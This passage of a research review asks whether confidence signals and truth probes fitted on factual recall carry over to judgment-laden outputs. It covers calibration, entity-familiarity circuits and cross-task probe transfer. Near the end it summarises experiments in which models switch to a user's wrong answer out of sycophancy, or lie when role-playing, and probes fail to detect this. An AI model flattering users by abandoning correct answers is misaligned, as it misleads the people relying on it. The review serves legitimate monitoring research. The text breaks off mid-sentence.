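# Do internal confidence signals validated on rote recall transfer to judgment-laden outputs?

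## What is an internal confidence signal, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. An internal confidence signal is a number, computed from the model's token probabilities, sampled answers or hidden states, that people interpret as how likely the output is to be right. Software can use this number to decide whether to withhold an answer, pass the question to a person, or send it to a more expensive model.

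Researchers have developed these signals mostly on questions with an answer key, a fixed reference answer that anyone can use to mark an output right or wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 tested their signal against the correctness of an answer. But people now often ask models for judgment-laden outputs, such as a moral verdict, a recommendation or a choice between two plans. The quality of these outputs depends on weighing considerations, and no reference answer settles it. It is far from obvious that a signal validated on trivia means anything for such outputs.

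### Hidden states and layers

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of the earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

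Hidden states determine the token probabilities, which in turn determine how often each answer appears in repeated sampling. Each step loses information, so a predictor with access to the hidden states has at least as much information as one that sees only the output. This is why reading hidden states is the central case here. The practical gain can be small, though. When Liang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered trivia questions correctly, features of the sampled answers' meanings alone scored 0.871, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Adding token probabilities and hidden states raised the score to 0.908.

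### The signals

The cheapest signal is the token probability itself. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 as its answer, the signal is 0.92. For a longer answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the probabilities multiply:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … 

Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of only about 0.35, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. Many methods average over length to compensate. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is a related measure of how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives. It is zero when one option has all the probability.

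Both quantities depend on wording, which is a problem when the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which all mean the same thing. They propose semantic entropy instead. They sample several answers (ten in the main experiments), group those that entail each other, and compute the entropy over the groups. Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten samples mean Paris, and about 0.50 in natural-log units if eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon.

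Semantic entropy has two limits. It detects arbitrary errors but not consistent ones, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, meaning no measured uncertainty. It also depends on how answers are grouped by meaning. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the grouping step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the score showed uncertainty about a launch date even though the samples did not really disagree.

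A probe works differently. It is a small classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and returns a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the hidden state and *b* is an offset. A weighted sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of questions, checks the answers against an answer key, stores the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and adjusts *w* and *b* until right answers score high and wrong ones score low. The vector *w* is the truth direction, the line in hidden-state space along which the two groups separate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 paper that uses this formula, gives the usual reason for using a classifier this simple, which is that it can show what a state encodes, while a more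 powerful one might learn the task by itself.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler method in *No Answer Needed*. They average the hidden states that preceded correct answers, average those that preceded wrong ones, and take the difference as *w*. Fitting takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor. In their models, the early layers predicted poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. Their score is a position along a line and is not meant as a probability.

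Verbalized confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. It serves as an external comparison for internal signals because measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but it can be badly off. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 out of 100 on its most confident answers and got about 82% of them right, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 on clean inputs was close to its stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Verbalized confidence can also differ from the internal signal. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction an accuracy probe uses is nearly orthogonal to the direction behind verbalized confidence.

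### Two probes that share a name

Some probes classify statements in the input as true or false. Others predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Both kinds are called "truthfulness" or "correctness" probes, and papers often cite them together, but they are trained on different labels.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits an input-truth probe. The model processes a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the probe uses the hidden state at the final token to predict whether the sentence is true. The model doesn't have to answer anything, and the label is the same for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit an output-correctness probe. They ask the model a question such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model generates anything, to predict whether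 its response will match the answer key. This label depends on the model as well as the question, because a large model may answer correctly where a small one does not.

Showing that a probe identifies true statements does not establish that it can identify errors in the model's own output. *Not One Belief* cites work showing that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. In that case, a probe for the truth of statements could perform well and still miss the error in the output. Transfer between the two therefore needs to be tested, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does by applying probes fitted on factual statements to question answering.

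### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet. If you drew one right and one wrong prediction and bet that the right one had the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you would win.

Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

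A signal is calibrated if its confidence values match how often the answers are right. Suppose a signal gives 0.8 to ten answers, of which eight are right, and 0.6 to another ten, of which three are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages these gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. Each group here has half the answers, so the error is 0.15.

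A signal can rank answers well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving all five scores in the AUROC example keeps every pair in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.83, but the average score drops to 0.31 while 60% of the answers are right. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 makes calibration exact, but the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

The second case occurs in real data. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared verbalized and internal confidence on clean images. The two were indistinguishable on plots of confidence against accuracy, but verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and internal confidence 0.92. The model had stated nearly the same high confidence every time. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that verbalized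 confidence, agreement among samples and an internal signal had calibration errors of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which were not significantly different. But agreement among samples had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence, meaning that it was much better at sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy.

Many papers report only one of the two measures, so readers can't tell how the signal performs on the other. Of the 146 correctness papers that Liang and colleagues counted, 81 reported only ranking measures.

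### The range of outputs

Five kinds of output recur throughout the evidence.

| Output | Example | What could mark it right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted answer | "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" | An answer key |
| Several valid answers | "Name a river in France." | A list, if someone can draw up a complete one |
| Long factual text | A one-page biography of a minor politician | A key for each claim, but none for the page |
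| Contested or value-laden verdict | "Should a hospital give its last ventilator to the younger of two patients?" | No key; people who agree on every fact still differ |
| Agent actions | A coding agent rewrites a module instead of patching it | Sometimes a test at the end, seldom a key for the step |

The rows differ in where the label comes from, not in difficulty. A competition mathematics problem that almost nobody can solve belongs in the first row. So does a forecast once the event has happened, because the outcome settles the correct answer, even though questions like those Sarfati and colleagues use call for a good deal of judgment. The source of the label affects the signals as early as the second row, where a model that names the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône equally often has high semantic entropy but no wrong answers. The spread in its answers reflects aleatoric uncertainty (the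 question has several correct answers) rather than epistemic uncertainty (the model lacks knowledge).

### Three senses of transfer

Transfer is how well a signal fitted or validated on one kind of task performs on another without refitting. "Performs" can mean three things.

The least demanding form of transfer is that the signal's ranking survives, which is enough for choosing the better of two answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) took an input-truth probe fitted on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. The probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. The offset of its scores had shifted, so the paper reports differences between scores rather than the scores themselves.

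A fixed cut-off, such as "act alone above 0.8", works only if the probabilities transfer as well. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on English mathematics problems and applied it to the same kind of problem in nine other languages. For Qwen3-4B, its AUROC was 0.729, against 0.758 for probes fitted in each language, but its calibration error was 0.125, against 0.031. The model solved 72% of the problems in English and under 15% in Swahili, so it is unsurprising that a given score no longer corresponded to the same success rate. Rescaling the scores with labelled multilingual examples, which cannot change their ranking, reduced the calibration error only to 0.099. Calibration does transfer in some cases. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), both ranking and calibration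 carried over between two mathematics datasets, MATH and GSM8K, though calibration worsened on the harder AIME problems.

In the third sense, a signal transfers if its score still tracks correctness on the new task, rather than something that merely accompanied correctness on the old one. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model endorses it when asked, two properties that usually coincide. Lu fitted directions on correctness labels in one domain and tested them in another, using only confident cases where the two properties disagree. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This shows that a score can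 carry over to a new domain while tracking something other than correctness. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters and Lu selected the cases for disagreement, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this matters in ordinary use.

The first two senses both require labels on the new task. AUROC requires examples of both right and wrong answers, and calibration requires knowing how often the output was right. For the ventilator question, nobody can provide these labels without first deciding what "right" means. A probe will still return a number for the model's verdict, because its only input is a hidden state.

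## What do these signals show on idioms and remembered facts?

Recall became the usual test bed for these signals largely because its answer keys are easy to produce. Public databases such as Wikidata list facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). A template turns each triple into a prompt, with the third item as the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,293 prompts from Wikidata and kept only relations whose correct answer anyone can verify, so that the evaluation would be well defined. Idioms are also useful because when a model completes one correctly, researchers have good reason to think it did so from memory.

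### Idioms as a test of memory

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) wanted to observe a model retrieving something it had memorized, not to build a confidence signal. They needed inputs that a model could hardly complete any other way, so they set two criteria. First, the sequence must have a single target, meaning that only one word completes it correctly, whatever text surrounds it. "Crying over spilt" ends in "milk", although wine and juice also spill. Second, the prompt must be irreducible, meaning that the target follows only from the whole prompt. "It's raining cats and" fails this criterion because "cats" alone is enough to make "dogs" likely. They argue that if a model completes a sequence that meets both criteria, it very probably recalled the sequence.

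They then filtered several collections of English idioms, dropping those with fewer than four words (since "break a" can end in "window" or "promise" as well as "leg"), those whose last word other models could guess from a fragment, and those whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. This removed 55.7% of the idioms, mostly for length, and left a set of 814 called IDIOMEM. They ran two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT, early language models that are tiny by current standards. The medium GPT-2 completed 364 of the idioms, which became its memorized set, and missed the other 450. They also used short Wikipedia passages as a further comparison.

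A model normally converts only its final hidden state into token probabilities. Haviv and colleagues applied the same conversion at every layer ℓ:

p^ℓ = softmax(E h^ℓ)

Here h^ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, E is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax rescales the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. This gives a "hidden" output distribution, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They tracked the rank and probability of the model's eventual prediction up through the layers.

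For memorized idioms, the models' predictions formed in two phases. In the first, candidate promotion, the predicted token rose from a rank in the thousands to the top of the list while its probability stayed close to zero. In the large GPT-2, this phase lasted until about layer 20, when the probability was still below 0.1. In the second, confidence boosting, the probability rose steeply to a final average above 0.6 in all four models. For idioms the model had not memorized and for the Wikipedia passages, the phases were much less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

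Linear classifiers given these ranks and probabilities separated memorized from non-memorized predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy, outperforming classifiers given only the final output. Haviv and colleagues also disabled parts of the medium GPT-2 while it completed 100 memorized idioms. Disabling parts of the early layers often changed the predicted word, while disabling parts of the upper layers rarely changed it and mostly just lowered its probability. The model therefore selected the word and raised its probability through largely separate computations.

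The last-word test is still in use. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) sorts idioms by whether newer models can supply the final word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver".

### Low probability was ambiguous from the start

The figure of 0.2 covers two different situations. When a model fails to complete an idiom, it has missed the only correct word, and its low probability reflects ignorance. A Wikipedia passage, however, usually has many acceptable continuations. Haviv and colleagues give the example "to get there fast, you can take this", which could continue with "route", "train" or "advice". A model that divides its probability evenly among five good words gives each of them 0.2 without making a mistake. Haviv and colleagues offer both explanations for their low figures. The difference matters little in a study of memory, but anyone who reads the probability as confidence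 has to account for it, because a system that withholds everything below 0.5 will withhold both kinds of output.

The same problem appeared when Haviv and colleagues tested facts. They took 17,855 statements from LAMA-UHN, each missing its last word. This dataset leaves out questions a model could guess from clues in a name. GPT-2 medium completed 786 correctly, and these completions showed the same two phases. But in the last two layers, their average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21, about the level of ordinary text. Haviv and colleagues suspected that the dataset listed one correct completion where the language allowed several. They checked 100 queries by hand, and 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five.

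*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) suggests another possible cause, a mechanism in the final layer that reduces overconfidence. After "The capital of X is", a model given no examples tended to favour safe words such as "not", and adding worked examples to the prompt made it more confident in the capital's name. The two explanations are compatible, since "not" is also a valid continuation of the sentence. Under either explanation, a probability of 0.21 is poor evidence about whether the model had stored the fact.

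Results on idioms are hard to carry over for a more basic reason. IDIOMEM's single-target criterion is meant to exclude predictions derived from context and general knowledge of language, which Haviv and colleagues argue always have plausible alternatives. This makes idioms the best case for interpreting low probability as ignorance. But recommendations and moral verdicts also have plausible alternatives, so IDIOMEM excludes by design the property that makes judgment-laden outputs hard to score.

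### How a model's response depends on a familiar name

Most facts in these datasets are about named things, and researchers have since found part of the mechanism that links a name's familiarity to whether the model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

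For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones that did. Some features in the middle layers responded almost exclusively to known entities, or almost exclusively to unknown ones, across all four types of entity. One was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and "Turquoise Submarine".

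These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the unknown-entity direction to the hidden state, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction also reduced attention from later parts of the model to the name, and the model normally retrieves facts about a name through this attention. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

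They then looked for a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones, leaving out refusals. The best one reached an AUROC of only 0.73. Even in factual recall, the model could recognize an entity and still answer incorrectly about it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. They replaced part of the model with more interpretable features and mapped how those features strengthen or suppress one another. The map suggested that the model refuses by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and features for known entities suppress it. Michael Jordan's name activates the known-entity features, and the model answers that he plays basketball. Michael Batkin's name does not, and the model apologizes. When the researchers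 artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

The circuit also explains why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. The model could not name any of his papers, but his name weakly activated the known-entity features, which suppressed the refusal. Strongly inhibiting those features eventually produced a refusal. This explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

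### Familiar names and wrong answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) later measured how far familiarity and accuracy diverge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Activations at the end of the question separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every size. From the smallest model to the largest, all five sampled answers were fully correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes. More lenient marking raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33, so the strict counts exaggerate the failure. Under both marking schemes, accuracy rose steeply with model size while the familiarity signal hardly changed.

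These models also almost never used the signal. Only two of their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes were refusals. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) similarly found a group of models that never refuse and produce a confident biography for any name.

Whether familiarity leads to a refusal therefore depends on the model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka shifted Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Shifting it one way raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way cut refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that controlled how the model started its reply but did not change which facts it could recall. A push towards refusal made every answer begin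 like a refusal, but only about a third ended up as refusals. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact.

Cheang and colleagues found that the signal is least useful when an error comes from an association the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model trained on many texts that mention "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly write that he studied there and wrongly write that he was born there, and the same association produces both sentences. To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. In LLaMA-3-8B, the detectors they tested separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated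 errors.

Some of that overlap follows from the sorting rule, which selects errors that depend on the name in the same way correct answers do. But interventions on other parts of the computation showed the same pattern. Associated errors made up 14% of responses about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. The detectors therefore do worst on errors about the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

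Training a model on new facts can also make the signal less reliable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the signal. They then trained seven models on new facts. All seven became more accurate, but the signal's AUROC fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Further training on the yes/no judgment itself repaired the signal.

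### What familiarity could mean when the task is to weigh reasons

Ferrando and colleagues caution that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to factual recall. Extending it to verdicts is conjecture, but we can work out what the signal would have to respond to there.

The question of which patient should get a hospital's last ventilator involves nothing obscure, and people have written about it at length. If the signal behaves as it does for names, it should be high for this question, and equally high whichever patient the model chooses, because it would measure exposure to the topic. Low familiarity could still be a useful warning when a recommendation depends on a drug or statute that the model has never encountered. High familiarity would rule out that source of error but would not show whether the model had weighed the considerations well.

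A model may also have seen one verdict many times alongside the dilemma. It could then reproduce that verdict by association, and the results of Cheang and colleagues suggest that its hidden states would look much like those of successful recall. The ventilator question has no answer key, so researchers can't use one to detect a mistake as they can with Obama's birthplace.

Lindsey and colleagues did study a task closer to weighing evidence. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a patient's symptoms and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. For a sudden severe headache, it suggested neck stiffness, and the map showed that the symptoms activated features for a type of brain bleed, which promoted that answer. A confidence signal for this task would need to reflect how strongly the symptoms favour one diagnosis over its rivals, not whether the model recognizes a name. In another case,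 where the model suggested asking about chest pain, the researchers could not tell whether it was comparing the likelihood of the two diagnoses.

Fu and colleagues tested a confidence signal that follows the model's reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked it, at successive points in each solution, whether it could solve the problem correctly. Its score moved closer to 0 or 1 as it wrote more. But they compared these scores with the model's own final yes or no, so the result shows growing certainty without showing whether the scores were accurate. They cite the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people judge whether they know something partly by how much comes to mind, though they do not claim that models work this way. If models did, a long argument for a verdict could raise the score just by being long.

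The missing answer key is a more direct problem for abstention research. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models and found that components in earlier layers build up a preference for answering, which later components favouring abstention often fail to overturn. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. One of the three benchmarks consists of open-domain questions and labels those with no definitive answer as unanswerable, so abstaining counts as correct. That rule is reasonable for a question about an unknowable future, but on the ventilator question it would count every verdict as an error, however good the reasons for it, even though the hospital has to decide.

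## Does a probe trained on one kind of fixed-answer task work on another?

Trivia questions and arithmetic problems both have answer keys, so researchers can measure how well a probe fitted on one transfers to the other. Transfer between these tasks is an easier case than the ventilator question, so if a probe fitted on trivia can't rank answers to arithmetic problems, there is little reason to trust its score for a moral verdict.

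Some papers report a truth direction that works on almost every task, while others report a different direction for each task. Differences in the tasks used to train the probes explain much of this disagreement.

### From predicting "I know" to task-specific errors

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in the large trivia dataset TriviaQA and used the share of correct answers as the training target. They fine-tuned the whole model, so training could change its hidden states, which fitting a probe leaves unchanged.

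Trained only on trivia, their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The ranking carried over well to arithmetic, but the probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.194. That score dropped to 0.042 when the training data included arithmetic and two other tasks. On LAMBADA, the model's confidence scores were uniformly low, so a fixed cut-off would have rejected nearly everything. Larger models transferred better.

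Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted ordinary probes to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The models gave free-form answers, and the probes used the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well within a single dataset. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best score based on token probabilities.

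When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, most still beat chance. But the transferred probes rarely beat the token-probability score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that require similar skills, such as the three that test factual recall. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

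Two choices in that experiment make transfer look better than it would be in use. The token and layer were the ones that worked best on the target dataset, and finding them requires labels from that dataset. The reported score was the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranks every wrong answer above every right one, which has an AUROC of 0, would count as perfect. Flipping such a probe's scores would fix it, but knowing to flip them also requires labels.

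In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that probes transfer poorly because their training data is too narrow. They first trained a probe for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

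They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds, where accuracy rose to about 70%. Most of the gain came from variety, since accuracy generally rose with each added kind of task, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. But most of the wrong answers were unused multiple-choice options or falsehoods written by another model, so the result is better evidence that a probe can recognize a false answer in the input than that it can catch the model's own mistakes.

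### Trivia, biology and mathematics

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used answers that the models themselves generated. They worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and checked their results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Phi 4 Mini. Their seven datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Another language model marked each answer against the key, and they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the answer.

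Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the others, but this transfer did not extend to biology or mathematics. For most pairs of datasets, the transferred probe did substantially worse than one trained on the target dataset.

To find out why, they compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. A second set of probes, fitted with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, used only some of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state and showed the same pattern. Pairs that transferred well shared more than 30% of the numbers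 they used, while most others shared less than 15%.

"Orthogonal" in the title is too strong for these figures. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a value of 0.4 suggests substantial shared structure. The drop in AUROC is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how one measures the angle.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to fix this failure by training a probe on six datasets and testing it on the seventh, but performance still fell substantially whichever dataset they held out. They then replaced the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chooses which networks to use for each input. These networks did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets, and they did worse than a probe trained on the held-out dataset, even when their settings were tuned on that dataset.

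A third attempt allowed the other tasks even more help. They took the six directions already fitted on the other datasets and looked for the best weighted sum:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

They chose the weights α using labelled examples from the target task. The resulting combination still performed worse than a probe fitted freely on that task, so the direction that best separates right answers from wrong ones there lies partly outside the span of the other six.

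In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, most datasets form their own clusters, with a smaller separation between right and wrong answers inside each one. This suggests why a probe can fail on a new task. A boundary that separates right from wrong answers in the trivia cluster may be at the wrong angle to separate them in the mathematics cluster.

### Same facts, more steps

Subject matter and difficulty change together in those comparisons. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* separates them by testing input-truth probes on statements that all draw on a small set of facts about cities, plus a parallel set of equations. Its main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the three others range from 2 to 9 billion parameters.

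| Task | What the model must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | One fact, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
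| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece, from a list of six |
| A1 to A3 | One, two or three arithmetic operations | 37 + 15 = 52 |

A probe fitted on F0 worked well on F1 and F2 in the later layers, and also on F3, where the model can check two cities without really counting. It did much worse on F4 and F5. A probe fitted on F3, the counting task just below F4, also did poorly on F4, with an AUROC of 0.57, while one fitted on F4 itself reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained usable information about whether F4 statements were true, but the F3 direction missed most of it.

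The researchers varied the length of the list and found that the probe's performance within the task dropped once the list reached three cities. They attributed the drop to the need to count. But longer lists also make longer statements, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of counting from the effect of length. Arithmetic showed a similar decline. A probe fitted on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

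Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good. Probes fitted on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. A probe could therefore transfer from arithmetic to geography but fail to transfer from simple geography tasks to slightly harder ones. That failure is discouraging for judgment-laden outputs, because weighing considerations usually requires holding several intermediate results at once, as the counting tasks do.

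In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on plain statements (F0) was nearly perfect on them but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements (F1), so it ranked false negated statements above true ones. The researchers traced this to two directions, one that separates true from false with or without negation and another that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and the stable direction dominated in later layers. Tests on plain statements alone would show no difference between a layer 5 probe and a layer 20 probe.

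The prompt also affects probe directions and transfer. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the probe directions for the simplest city tasks almost orthogonal to those fitted without the added text. Transfer to these tasks from one-operation equations rose from 0.96 to 1.00, but transfer to the counting tasks remained poor.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

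In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer across more varied material. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and repeated key tests on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their statements fall into five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. They placed each statement or verdict in the assistant's part of a chat and averaged the hidden states over that text.

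Probes fitted on any one type worked well on the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The statements were simple, mostly well-known facts, so the result fits the good transfer among F0 to F2.

They then tested two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics and recorded its answer. They asked again, this time with a short biography in which the user claims expertise and prefers a particular option. If the model switched to the user's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a control that used the same question and biography, except that the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

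In expectation-inverted lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label a true statement as the lie.

Probes fitted on ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both, close to chance. A probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. The labels explain some of that low score, because a probe that tracked plain truth would rank the expectation-inverted dataset backwards. The failure shows that truth and compliance with an instruction are different properties, so it is weak evidence against a general truth direction.

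The sycophancy failure is harder to explain away. Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every switched answer was wrong. The probes still failed to detect these errors.

Part of this gap seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes fitted on the four non-ethical types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A transfer result for one version of a model may therefore not hold after further training. The same effect appeared in two Qwen models, but only with stronger constraints on the probes' weights.

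### When the angle between probes predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also proposed a better way to compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension of the hidden state equal importance, although hidden states hardly vary along most of them. Their version weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the target data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

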